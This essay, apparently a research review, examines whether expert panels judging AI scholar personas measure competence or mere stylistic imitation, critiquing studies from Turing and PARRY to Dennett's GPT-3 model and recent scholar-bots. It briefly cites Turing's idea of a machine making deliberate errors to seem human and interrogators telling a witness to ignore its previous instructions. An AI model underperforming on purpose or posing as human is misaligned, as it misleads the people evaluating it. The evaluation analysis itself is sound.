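# Can blinded expert panels tell a scholar's competence from an imitation of the scholar's style?

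## What does an imitation test measure, and what would count as a scholar's competence?

A scholar persona is a language model instructed or trained to answer as a particular scholar would. Researchers now build such personas from the published work of established academics and ask other academics to judge the results. Deng and Liu (2026), in *The Relic Condition*, did this for two humanities and social science scholars, and their judges placed both personas at or above the rank of Senior Lecturer. That verdict could mean that the personas do a scholar's work well, or only that they sound like someone who does. Telling these apart was a problem long before language models, and discussions of it usually start from a guessing game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950.

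### Turing's game and the oral examination

Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he replaced it with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and asks them questions, which they answer in typescript. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. The interrogator must then say which is the man and which is the woman. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when a man played it.

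Popular accounts tend to omit that last comparison, although Turing proposed to score the machine against the man's success at passing for a woman. People usually quote instead his statement that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was a forecast for around the year 2000, not the criterion.

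In an imitation test, judges try to tell an imitator (a machine or a person) from the real thing by its answers. The test directly measures whether the judges can tell the two apart, and recent results give reason for caution about inferring ability from a pass. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran the three-party game with several language models. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it had instructions to play a specific human character, and in 36% when it had no such instructions. The underlying model was the same both times, so a difference in what it had learned cannot explain the gap. Bergen thinks the models won by making mistakes as people do, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

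The score on an imitation test depends as much on the judges as on the machine. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), 36 people in Finland each questioned a person and a model in Finnish. Seventeen judges ended with the right answer, 16 ended with the wrong one, and the researchers counted the other three as undecided because they had so little confidence. That is about what chance would give, and either good mimicry or poor judging would produce it. The judges' stated reasons help a little in telling which it was. In 23 exchanges a judge took colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human, and two of those judgements were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. The judges were relying on wording, which the model could imitate.

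Turing also briefly described another kind of test. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that people already use the viva voce, or oral examination, to address this sort of doubt about one another. He regarded it as his own game with player B left out, which examiners use to discover whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

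Turing imagined part of an oral examination about a sonnet that opens with the line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner then brings up Mr Pickwick and Christmas, which is a winter's day, and the candidate replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Because each follow-up question depends on the previous answer, a candidate who had only memorised remarks about sonnets could not have prepared for the question about Mr Pickwick.

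Without player B there is no identity to guess, and the examiner can only judge whether the answers are good. Turing treated this kind of examination, the viva, as a version of his game. For judging scholars it is better to keep the two apart, because a machine can do well at one by doing badly at the other. Turing saw this in the case of arithmetic. A machine that added quickly and correctly would give itself away, so he expected a well-programmed one to make deliberate errors, which would lose marks in an arithmetic examination. In one of his specimen exchanges, the witness takes thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and is out by a hundred. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* describes a 1952 radio discussion in which he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

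### An expert in the interrogator's chair

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had spent decades building programs to rival human specialists, objected instead that Turing's judge has to combine every dimension of intelligence into one verdict about humanness. A machine as good as Einstein at creating physical theories, but poor at ordinary language, would fail the test.

Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, proposed testing the quality of reasoning within a specialised field. The organisers choose three fields from natural science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field the machine plays against a member of the US National Academies, and another member from the same field judges without knowing which player is which. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations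 and theories, as one might with a colleague, then says which player is the colleague. The organisers can repeat the game with new pairs of experts to improve the statistics. They can also confine the conversation to the field's jargon, so that a weak grasp of everyday English does not decide the result. The machine meets the challenge if the judge cannot reliably identify the colleague in one of the three fields.

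This is a real improvement, because an astrophysicist can set a hard problem in astrophysics and check the solution, which a lay interrogator can't do. But the judge is still identifying which contestant is the machine. Feigenbaum noticed that a machine far beyond human level would therefore fail his test, because it would be easy to spot from solutions and theories that no human had yet reached. A less capable machine might partly succeed if the conversation stays within jargon, by relying on what sociologists call interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's technical talk without the ability to do its work.

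A scholar's competence is the ability to do scholarly work well, including on new problems and in cases where someone can check the answer. It does not depend on resembling anyone. This makes a scholar persona unusual to assess, since its makers usually want it both to resemble the scholar and to be competent.

### How people build a scholar persona

The easiest way to make a model imitate a scholar is to give it an instruction. This can be a single line telling the model to answer as a named person would, or a longer profile of that person. Kassis (2026), in *мімео*, tried both, and had the model write the longer profile from memory.

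A more laborious method is to have software distil the scholar's articles, books or talks into a few pages of principles, distinctions and quotations. The model receives this file with each task. Deng and Liu used personas of this type. Kassis's tool writes such files from public sources. Its file for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy begins with a list of core principles, the first of which is "Build from Scratch to Understand".

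Retrieval gives the model passages from the scholar's texts instead of a summary, using a search program to find the passages that match each question. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the scholar's own writing and, unlike instructions, files and retrieval, changes the model's internal parameters.

The method used to build an imitation may affect how well it captures a person's style and views. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier study based on one volunteer's decade of private messages. In that study, further training reproduced everyday chat style better, while methods based on retrieval and memory reproduced the person's opinions and preferences better. This result is only suggestive for scholars, because chat messages are very different from monographs.

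All these methods add the scholar's material to a base model that can already do a great deal. This is easy to forget when the output carries a famous name.

### Four sources of a good verdict

Kassis distinguishes three effects a persona might have. In his example, a small AI laboratory wants to choose its next research direction and gives its model a file on the AI researcher Richard Sutton. The file might help the model quote Sutton (knowledge access), make its answer sound like Sutton (a recognizable persona), or change which direction it recommends (judgment transfer). Kassis tests these separately because success at one is no evidence of success at another.

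A panel that reads only the finished work has a harder job, because some of what it admires may not come from the file. In an invented example, a journal editor asks a persona of Hallam, an economic historian who has spent thirty years on grain markets, to referee a manuscript. The manuscript argues that grain exports caused a famine in one river valley in the 1690s, and its evidence is a long run of prices from a single town. A panel of historians thinks the persona's report is excellent. Why might they think so?

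One possible explanation for what the report gets right is the base model's own ability. The report points out that a table in the manuscript counts the harvest of 1693 twice, an error that can be caught without knowing anything about Hallam. In Kassis's engineering tasks, the model with no persona found at least 95% of the problems on his lists.

The report may also benefit from general features of academic style that bad referee reports have too. It summarises the argument fairly before criticising it, separates major points from minor ones, and notes that the author has not engaged with the recent literature.

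Hallam also has a recognisable voice, or stylistic signature, which is the wording, rhythm, favourite distinctions and habitual references by which readers know an author. She always separates scarcity from dearth, and she asks who kept the book for any set of figures. Both habits appear in the report, and a colleague on the panel recognises her at once.

The last component is Hallam's judgement. Suppose the town clerk recorded the prices that the magistrates had fixed instead of the prices that buyers paid. Hallam has never published anything about this town, but if she were shown the manuscript, she would reject it because fixed prices cannot reveal a shortage, however tidy the rest of the paper was. A persona with her judgement would reject it for the same reason.

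A report can easily have Hallam's voice without her judgement, or the reverse. A referee could ask, in exactly Hallam's cadence, who kept the book, but fail to notice that the answer defeats the paper's argument and recommend minor revisions. Another referee could write in two flat sentences that the prices are official ones and that the argument therefore fails. This second report would show Hallam's judgement with none of her voice, and it is not obvious that a panel would prefer it. Access to Hallam's writings further complicates the panel's assessment, because a quotation from one of her old chapters may settle a disputed point or may merely remind the panel of her.

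Even the right decision might not come from Hallam's material. Many historians know that official prices mislead, so a base model might reject the paper for the same reason without the Hallam file. The panel would then be right to praise the decision, but the credit would belong to the base model. Crediting Hallam's material requires cases in which Hallam and the base model would decide differently, and Kassis recommends including such decisions in the next round of experiments.

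Hallam may also distrust tithe records more than the evidence warrants. If so, a persona that dismisses a sound argument from tithe records has copied her judgement faithfully but written a poor report. Judgement transfer, deciding new cases as the scholar would, is therefore not the same as competence, although the two will often coincide when the scholar is good.

A panel's favourable verdict could be due to the base model's ability, the academic manner, the scholar's voice or the scholar's judgement. The historians who admired the Hallam report could have been responding to any of these, and their praise alone does not show which.

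### Blinding, comparators and forced choice

Blinding means hiding from judges who or what produced the work they assess. Turing's labels and typed answers are an early example. This keeps judges' expectations about machines or a famous name from influencing the assessment. Blinding is limited with scholar personas because removing Hallam's name from the report does not remove her habits of phrase, so a judge who knows her work may still attribute the report to her.

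A human comparator is work by people of known rank, mixed in with the model's work and judged in the same way. In Turing's game, the man plays this part. If interrogators mistake him for the woman in three games out of ten, the machine has to do about as well. For a claim about academic rank, the comparator supplies the scale. If a panel judges the Hallam report to be the work of a senior lecturer but, equally blind, says the same of reports by doctoral students, its verdict on the persona is much weaker evidence of rank. Human comparators help a panel judge the level of the work but not its source. To judge the source, the panel would also need to see what the base model writes without the file.

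In a forced choice the judge must pick one of several answers, so the rate expected from guessing is known in advance: 50% with two candidates and 25% with four names. Kassis recommends forced choice among shuffled names because otherwise the order of the options and the judges' freedom to abstain can determine the score. Segersven and Henttonen made their judges choose but then counted the least confident choices as undecided. They subtracted incorrect identifications from correct ones and divided by the total, including the undecided ones. Guessing gives zero on average, and the final verdicts gave (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03.

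A score well above the guessing rate is solid evidence that something in the text identifies the scholar, but we can't tell from the score what it is. If judges picked Hallam's name from a list of four in 60% of cases, her question about who kept the book could explain the entire result.

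## How did one study conclude that scholar-bots work at Senior Lecturer level?

In April 2026, Deng and Liu presented two personas that they call scholar-bots. Each bot imitates a leading figure in critical heritage studies, the study of who decides what counts as heritage and whose interests the decision serves. Deng and Liu withhold the scholars' names and call them Scholar A and Scholar B. The bots had to supervise, referee, lecture and debate. The lowest rank that any judge recommended for either bot was Senior Lecturer, an Australian title that Deng and Liu equate roughly with tenured associate professor in the United States.

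Deng and Liu present the result as a warning that if academic publishing makes a scholar's way of reasoning easy to extract and cheap to run, the published record becomes raw material for the scholar's replacement. They call this the Relic condition, after the devices in cyberpunk fiction that hold a working copy of someone's mind and the older sense of a relic as something left behind. The warning holds only if the bots are good at scholarly work and the scholars' writings made them good at it. The study offers some evidence that the bots are good, but very little that the writings are the reason.

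### Turning publications into a file

Scholar A's corpus contained 68 items (8 books, 8 chapters and 52 papers), or about 1,742 pages by the study's count. Scholar B's contained 35 items (21 papers, 8 long-form works and 6 chapters). Deng and Liu used no web searches or biographical material to write the files. They also did not seek the scholars' consent, because they were testing whether an outsider could do this without permission.

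The researchers extracted what they call eight layers of reasoning from each corpus. Most of these concern how the scholar thinks: what the scholar takes the object of study to be, which concepts and analytical moves recur, what separates a strong argument from a weak one, and which moves the scholar refuses to make. The rest cover whom the scholar cites and why, how the scholar organises prose, and how the scholar's views developed. The researchers counted a feature only if it appeared in at least two independent texts or three independent arguments. They gave more weight to books and methodologically central papers than to editorials and short notices.

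Deng and Liu then rewrote these features as instructions in nine modules. For example, the procedural module lists the scholar's usual analytical steps, the evaluative module sets thresholds for good and bad argument, and the activation module governs when the persona should engage and how it should mark uncertainty. They gave the instructions to GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex at a very high reasoning setting, and did not train the model further.

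Developers call such a set of instructions a skill. In *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that makes skills from a person's documents and messages. It stores the person's working practices in one file and their manner of expression in another. A user can load either file alone, and the researchers recommend comparing these partial versions with the full skill. They do not claim that their skills reproduce a person or improve anyone's work.

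Deng and Liu report no such comparison. Their file has a rhetorical module, which preserves the scholar's rhythm and organisation of language, and an intertextual module, which reconstructs the scholar's citation habits. These make up much of a scholar's style, and the judges received them together with everything else. Deng and Liu maintain that the likeness comes mainly from the order in which a scholar defines the object, admits evidence and ranks objections, rather than from word choice. They could have tested this by running the bots without the rhetorical module.

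The rule against outside material also applied only to the file. GPT-5.4's training data very probably included work by two internationally prominent scholars, along with other people's summaries and criticisms of it.

### Four tasks and their ratings

For the supervision task, each bot annotated a real early-stage doctoral proposal. For peer review, both bots refereed the same unpublished manuscript. For lecturing, they wrote scripts for particular courses. For the panel task, they debated each other about a set of confirmation slides, which Australian doctoral candidates present to show that their projects are ready to proceed.

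These tasks are narrower than their names suggest. A doctoral supervisor works with a student for years, whereas the bots commented on one document. The lecturing task had no audience or questions. In the debates, each bot answered another bot running on the same base model, and the main text mentions no human examiner who followed up weak answers, as the examiner does in Turing's oral examination.

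Three senior academics each assessed both bots on supervision, peer review and lecturing, which produced 18 reports. Every report on supervision and peer review found that the bot had met the benchmark. The assessors had more reservations about the lecture scripts, mostly because they lacked a question-and-answer segment or needed reformatting. Each assessor also recommended an academic rank for each bot. For Scholar A the three recommendations were Senior Lecturer, Associate Professor with conditions, and Professor. For Scholar B they were Senior Lecturer, Senior Lecturer with a strong upward indication, and Associate Professor.

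The study's most precise-looking figures, averages of 4.6 out of 5 for peer review, 4.4 for supervision and 4.2 for lecturing, all come from one reviewer's marks for Scholar B. The peer-review average combines 5 for sense of standards, 5 for proportionality, 4 for defensibility, 5 for actionability and 4 for consistency. The lowest mark was 3, for how well the lecture would stand up to questions. Most reports on Scholar A gave no itemised marks, although one lecture reviewer gave about 8 out of 10.

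Evaluators marked the debates out of 10 for rigour, evidence, responsiveness, clarity and originality. The third debate had two evaluators and added a bot built from the work of another heritage scholar, Scholar C.

| Debate | Format | Scholar A | Scholar B | Scholar C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 rounds, A opens | 8.2 | 8.5 | – |
| Second | 15 rounds, B opens | 7.9 | 8.8 | – |
| Third | 15 turns, three bots | 8.9 and 8.3 | 8.9 and 8.6 | 9.1 and 8.8 |

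Deng and Liu added Scholar C only to stress-test the other two, but both evaluators gave it the highest score in the debate.

Finally, ten research students tried the bots on academic questions of their own and rated them on a seven-point scale. The averages were 6.8 for reliability of information, theoretical depth and logical rigour, 6.6 for academic knowledge and 6.4 for inspiring new ideas. Nine of the ten had used the bots to compare theories. Seven said they would pay more for such a bot than they currently spent on language models. Deng and Liu treat the survey as exploratory and acknowledge that the ratings bunch at the top of the scale.

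### What the judges could not compare

The authors report neither blinding nor human comparators in the main text. They do not say whether the three academics knew that a machine had written the work, or whose thinking the machine was imitating. Their outline of the supplement lists task dossiers, evaluation records and sample score sheets, but does not mention blinding or comparators. They also do not include the absence of either among the study's seven limitations, which mostly concern the uneven format of the records and the small student survey.

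The study's main finding is that the scholar-bots work at Senior Lecturer level, but it included no human work for comparison, so that rank isn't tied to any scale. The paper uses the word "benchmark", but its main text gives neither a passing score nor an example of human work that just passes.

It is also unclear what the assessors meant by Senior Lecturer. Charles Sturt University's *A Guide to Evidence in Promotion* (2024) equates the title with Level C, the third of five grades in Australia's national scheme. Under the award that sets minimum pay and standards for academic staff, published by the Fair Work Ombudsman, a Level C academic makes "a significant contribution to the discipline at the national level". Universities ask candidates to document such contributions. UTS's *Academic promotion policy* requires applicants for senior lecturer to submit a CV with their publications, research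 income and grants. UNSW's *Academic Promotions Procedure* (2024) likewise lists evidence of recognition and leadership at national and international level.

The bots had no such record. The strictest assessor in the study argued that any rank above Senior Lecturer would require publications, grant leadership and completed supervisions, none of which the assessors could see. Deng and Liu conclude that this missing evidence, rather than any fault in the work, kept that assessor's recommendation at Senior Lecturer. But Senior Lecturer also requires some of the same evidence. The assessors must have been answering a looser question, perhaps what rank of academic usually produces work like this. With nothing to compare the work against, they relied on their memory of colleagues' work.

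Another problem is that a person who had built the bots also chose their test material. The author had written the doctoral proposal, the manuscript and the confirmation slides. The UNSW profile page *Cleo Deng* lists Deng as a PhD candidate in the built environment with an interest in heritage studies, which probably explains why these documents were available. Using unpublished material has an advantage, because GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have seen it in training. But readers cannot check the referee reports against the manuscript, since the authors keep both confidential until the manuscript is published.

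More seriously, Deng and Liu report no independent list of what was wrong with the manuscript or the proposal, so an assessor who found a bot's criticism accurate was giving a second opinion, not checking it against a known answer. An experienced academic's second opinion is useful, but it is weaker evidence of competence than a bot's finding an error that someone had already confirmed. It also provides little information about errors that both the bot and the assessor missed.

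The students all knew the author personally, and the author's team invited them to test the bots in person or by video call. Deng and Liu suggest that acquaintance may have made the ratings more reliable, because the students understood the purpose of the exercise and how seriously to take it. They add that it does not guarantee neutrality, but this caveat is too weak. A student who understands what a friend hopes to find has a reason to be generous, and the study had no anonymous group for measuring that effect.

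Deng and Liu call their study an existence proof, which is a fair reply to the complaint that two scholars from one subfield are too few. A single clear case would be enough to show that a scholar-bot can work at Senior Lecturer level. But this case is not clear, and assessing more scholars in the same way would not make it clearer. Nobody appears to have published a reply or a replication. An exact replication would be difficult because Deng and Liu have withheld the prompts and skill files so that the paper cannot serve as a manual.

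### Would GPT-5.4 have done as well without the file?

Deng and Liu recognise that the base model might account for the scholar-bots' performance. They say they tried the same four kinds of task on the chat versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, using the strongest reasoning settings generally available. In the author's judgement, none of these reached passing quality across the tasks "as a set".

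The comparison with plain models would be the most important in the study if it came with results, but the paper gives no scores or sample outputs from them. The author judged the plain models without the three senior academics. The plain models also ran in chat interfaces and the bots in a coding agent, so the file was not the only difference. The standard is demanding too, since a model could referee and supervise very well but still fail on the tasks as a set because it wrote a poor lecture.

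The paper then narrows its claim to say only that "benchmark-attaining, scholar-differentiated performance" appeared once the files were added. But a plain model with no instruction to imitate anyone could hardly produce scholar-differentiated work, so that half of the claim is true almost by definition. It doesn't support the other half, that the files raised the quality of the work to the benchmark.

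The base model also seems to have been strong already. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, with no scholar's file, the model matched or beat industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons on GDPval, a test of well-specified professional tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks include sales presentations and accounting spreadsheets, so the figure does not show that GPT-5.4 can supervise a doctorate. But the result makes it quite likely that the plain model could write a competent referee report, and the author's unreported trials are not enough to rule that out.

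### How well do the authors' defences hold up?

Deng and Liu's main evidence against a generic explanation is that the bots had different strengths. Assessors praised Scholar A's bot for drawing careful conceptual distinctions, such as between heritage and heritage-like attachment, or between talk of public participation and actual shifts in authority. They praised Scholar B's bot for turning concepts into research designs and for tracing how digital infrastructure affects the visibility of heritage claims. This contrast appeared in all three sets of assessments, in different words, and Deng and Liu say it matched the two scholars' known profiles.

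This is decent evidence that the files changed what the model wrote. It is much weaker evidence that the writing was good, because recognising a scholar's known traits is better evidence of resemblance than of quality. An editor can learn to tell two referees apart by their habitual complaints without learning whether either complaint is justified. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the extraction step looked for each scholar's recurring distinctions and refusals, and the files instructed the model to apply them.

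The finding about rank concerns the level of the work, which was much the same for the two bots. Their different files can explain why one was stricter about concepts and the other more practical. But the bots shared a base model, a reasoning setting and an extraction method, and any of these could explain why both did well.

Even the bots' resemblance to the scholars may not depend much on the 103 publications. When Kassis compared personas built from sources with personas a model had written without them, his AI judges identified the expert at least as easily from the version written without sources. GPT-5.4's training data may have included enough about two famous heritage scholars for it to tell them apart without the publications. One of the imitated scholars inspected their own persona in a formal face-to-face discussion, but the study's main text does not report what the scholar thought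 of it.

Deng and Liu also cite the debates as evidence. When they reversed the speaking order, the new opener took more of the initiative, but each bot kept its theoretical commitments, priorities and habits of refusal. They argue that generic fluency would have produced broadly similar debates whichever bot spoke first. It is hard to see why, since whoever opens a debate tends to set its agenda, and a model that follows the same file in both debates should keep the same commitments. Two copies of GPT-5.4 with one-line instructions to play a sceptical theorist and a practical methodologist might well have behaved the same way, but the study includes no such pair.

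The reversal changed the order of the debate and also lengthened it from 10 rounds to 15. Either change could have contributed to Scholar A's score falling from 8.2 to 7.9 and Scholar B's rising from 8.5 to 8.8. Stability alone does not show quality, since a debater can consistently defend a bad position for 15 rounds.

The authors' remaining defence is that a university only needs a bot that referees papers or diagnoses problems in a thesis well enough, at a lower price, not one that equals Scholar A. This is plausible as a prediction about what institutions will accept, and the study gives it some support, because three senior academics read the bots' work and found it acceptable. But a referee report that misses a fatal error is inadequate however mature it sounds, and the study did not check whether the bots had missed any, so it does not establish that their work was adequate.

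This defence also weakens the larger warning about publication. An institution that wants only adequate work doesn't need a bot that resembles Scholar A, and it may not need Scholar A's writings either. If plain GPT-5.4 can referee adequately, a university looking for cheap referees could use it as it is, and the rules on consent and compensation that Deng and Liu propose for scholars whose reasoning has been extracted would not apply.

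## What follows when experts cannot tell the model from the scholar?

Deng and Liu's assessors had no human work to compare with the scholar-bots' work, but an earlier experiment included a scholar's own answers. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) asked the philosopher Daniel Dennett ten questions, put the same questions to a language model trained on his writings, and had experts on his work try to pick out his answers. The experts succeeded about half the time, and the researchers concluded that much of the machine's output was very good.

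The model was GPT-3, which is now several generations old, so the scores are out of date. But anyone who wants to judge a scholar persona by its resemblance to the scholar has to infer "the work is good" from "experts struggle to tell", and that inference does not depend on the model's age.

### Ten questions for Daniel Dennett

Dennett cooperated with the project and supplied his philosophical writings in digital form. The researchers fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on most of them, about two million words from books, articles and interviews. They then wrote ten questions, most with several parts, on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. Dennett answered each in 40 to 122 words. The model received the same questions laid out as an interview, with Dennett's name where the answer should begin.

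The researchers collected four machine answers to each question without selecting them for quality. They discarded answers much shorter than Dennett's, one that described his view in the third person and one that might have caused offence. They cut each remaining answer at the first full stop after it reached roughly the length of Dennett's. They also standardised quotation marks and dashes so that nobody could use these as clues.

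Each judge saw the five answers in random order, picked the one they thought was Dennett's, and then rated all five for how closely they resembled what Dennett might say. Dennett or Strasser had nominated the 25 experts, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of his work. Another 302 judges were readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, and 45% of these had a doctorate in philosophy. The last group was 98 paid online participants with university degrees, most of whom had never heard of Dennett. They answered only five questions each and were asked to find the answer by "the actual human philosopher".

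The experts averaged 5.08 correct answers out of ten, or 51%. The blog readers averaged 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The lay participants got 24% right, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 20% expected from guessing.

The experts got 51% right, well short of the 80% or more that the researchers had predicted. Much of the result's force comes from that gap, but the 80% was only a forecast. The study included no human imitator, such as a doctoral student who had read all of Dennett and could write like him, so it is hard to say whether 51% is a poor score against a good imitation. The score is also imprecise because there were only 25 experts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 60%.

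### Why 51% was not a coin flip

A score of about half would match guessing in a test with two options. Another group of experts also scored 51% in 1972, and in their case that was no better than chance.

In one test, the experts were psychiatrists and the imitator was PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient in a typed interview. PARRY searched each of the interviewer's sentences for signs of hostility or goodwill, raised or lowered three variables that stood for fear, anger and mistrust, and then picked a reply from lists of ready-made sentences. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) decided in advance that they would consider the simulation successful if psychiatrists using a diagnostic interview could not distinguish its behaviour from a patient's.

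In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists each interview PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without telling them that one was a program. Colby and Hilf then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of the two interviews was with a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Because psychiatrists might not know how to recognise a program, they also asked 100 computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right.

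Both studies produced a 51% and a 48%, but the percentages mean different things because a psychiatrist who guessed had one chance in two of being right, while a Dennett expert had one in five. The usual correction for guessing assumes that a judge either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options. If k is the share of questions the judge knows and g is the guessing rate, the expected score is k + (1 − k) × g. Solving for k gives (score − g) / (1 − g), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a guesser. For the Dennett experts, it is (0.508 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 0.385.

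| Judges | Options | Correct | Guessing rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts | 5 | 51% | 20% | 0.39 |
| Blog readers | 5 | 48% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Lay participants | 5 | 24% | 20% | 0.05 |
| Psychiatrists (PARRY) | 2 | 51% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Computer scientists (PARRY) | 2 | 48% | 50% | −0.04 |

The predicted 80% would have been 0.75 on this scale, so the experts managed about half of the discrimination that the researchers expected.

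The experts chose Dennett's answer 51% of the time. The four machine answers shared the other 49%, or about 12% each, so an expert was roughly four times as likely to choose Dennett's answer as any particular machine answer. If that ratio held with just one machine answer on the page, the experts would have been right about 80% of the time. This rough estimate suggests that people who had read a lot of Dennett could usually tell his answer from a single GPT-3 answer, though they found it harder to pick his out from among four.

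The assumption behind the correction is crude, because people often have partial knowledge. An expert who could always rule out three of the machine answers, and then guessed between the two answers left, would score 50% without ever being sure. Something like this probably happened, since nine of the 40 machine answers got no votes. The correction also does not account for experts whose knowledge leads them to the wrong answer, as apparently happened on two questions.

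### Dave, Jerry and the robot

The experts did best on two questions about other philosophers, David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Dennett knew both men and called them "Dave" and "Jerry". The machine answers used their surnames, apart from one that used only pronouns. The researchers had standardised the dashes but not the names, and some participants later told them that they had noticed the difference.

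Two of the ten questions partly tested whether a judge knew how Dennett addressed his friends. Without them, the experts' average drops to 44%. Leaving them out may be too harsh, since some experts could have recognised Dennett's answers without the first names. Experts scored 72% on the question about the nature of the self and 64% on the one about animal suffering, and later discussion suggested that they had relied mainly on style and content for those two.

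The question of whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs had the opposite result. Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on beliefs, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Five of the 25 experts chose Dennett's answer. Eleven chose a machine answer which said that some existing robots already have beliefs and cited the work of Rodney Brooks at MIT. Eight chose another machine answer, even though it made the odd mistake of rebutting a claim nobody had made, that a chess computer's representations are superior to a human being's.

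Many experts rejected Dennett's real answer because it seemed to conflict with some of his early work, which can be read as generous about ascribing beliefs to machines. Dennett later wished he had added that chess computers are very limited agents, whose moves we can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. The experts were comparing each answer with what they knew from his books, and on this question the machine's answer matched the books better than his own did. Among lay participants, who lacked this knowledge, 38% got the question right, compared with 20% of the experts. The groups are small and the gap may be luck, but there is no sign that knowing Dennett's work helped here.

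On free will, the most popular answer was a machine's, which 11 experts chose, while eight chose Dennett's. The machine's answer calls the question huge and complex, then says that there are different types of freedom and gives one example, the absence of physical constraint. The researchers note that this is a standard point among compatibilists like Dennett, who think that people can be free even if physical forces determine everything they do. But the question asked whether human beings have free will and which kinds of freedom are worth having. The answer the experts saw addresses neither, although the researchers may have removed the part that did when they cut it at the target length.

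Some of the resemblance was in the phrasing. The researchers searched Dennett's writings for every five-word sequence in the test answers. They found 124 different matches in the model's 3,240 words and 18 in Dennett's own 745, or about 38 and 24 per thousand words. Most of the longer matches were stock phrases of analytic philosophy, and a plagiarism checker found no passage resembling the training texts, so the model was not copying paragraphs. The researchers suggest that it may have been a "supernormal" Dennett, more likely to use his favourite phrases than he was. If so, a judge who went by phrasing would have had some reason to prefer the model's answers.

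### Would a conversation have exposed the model?

Schwitzgebel and colleagues emphasise that "our experiment is not a 'Turing test'", because the judges could not ask questions. They assume that Dennett experts would reliably have distinguished him from the model in a proper conversation. Colby and Hilf similarly admitted that PARRY would have failed a test with their ideal judges, who would know both psychiatry and computing and would conduct the interviews themselves.

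They were probably right about GPT-3 and PARRY. It doesn't follow that conversation is a general remedy, and more recent tests have given conflicting results.

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) ran the three-player game at a New Zealand university with no time limit. Of 37 interrogators, 36 correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. In Turing's man-and-woman game, which the researchers ran as the standard for comparison, only 16 of 37 interrogators were right, so the model clearly failed. The researchers argue that the five-minute limit in other studies discourages interrogators from probing further, and nearly all of their own games lasted longer than that.

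They also report that the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. This finding is weaker than it looks, because interrogators gave only one wrong verdict in the games against the computer, so the data could hardly have shown an effect of length. Interrogators who spotted the machine early could also stop early.

An experiment with games of fixed length gives better evidence. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) followed their five-minute games with 396 games of exactly 15 minutes, in which people exchanged nearly three times as many messages. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, but took ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human in only 17%, so they were not simply guessing. In the Finnish test, games lasted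 between 30 and 100 minutes, and the judges still performed at chance.

The New Zealand test used an older model than these two, and that alone may explain the different result. The instructions also differed. Temtsin and colleagues told their model to pose as a local student, make frequent grammatical errors and reply in formal language, while Jones and Bergen told theirs to use slang.

A longer conversation helps judges assess competence only if they spend it checking whether the answers are any good, as in Turing's oral examination. In the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61% of cases and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The most accurate interrogators were the few who typed nonsense or ordered the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Jones and Bergen can't say whether these tricks worked or whether sharper interrogators happened to use them. Even if the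 tricks did work, a strange reaction to a row of random letters would show only that the witness is probably a machine, not how well it can reason.

### One model, two pass rates

The strongest reason not to treat pass rates as a measure of ability is still that GPT-4.5 passed more often in the five-minute games when it was given a character to play. Both sets of instructions told it that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and both supplied recent news and details of the game. One set also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With that addition, undergraduates took it for the human in 69% of games instead of 28%, and people recruited online did so in 76% instead of 42%.

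Systems with very different abilities also had similar pass rates. GPT-4o, a large language model that could write essays and computer code, passed as human in 21% of games when it was given no persona. ELIZA, a set of rules from the 1960s, passed in 23%. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so sarcastic or rude. Pass rates can also vary widely between systems of the same ability, so they do not reliably measure ability.

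Jones and Bergen respond to the objection that the model passed only because of its instructions. They argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This is a good defence of the claim that the model passed, but it doesn't show that the model is intelligent, because instructions to use slang don't make a model intelligent.

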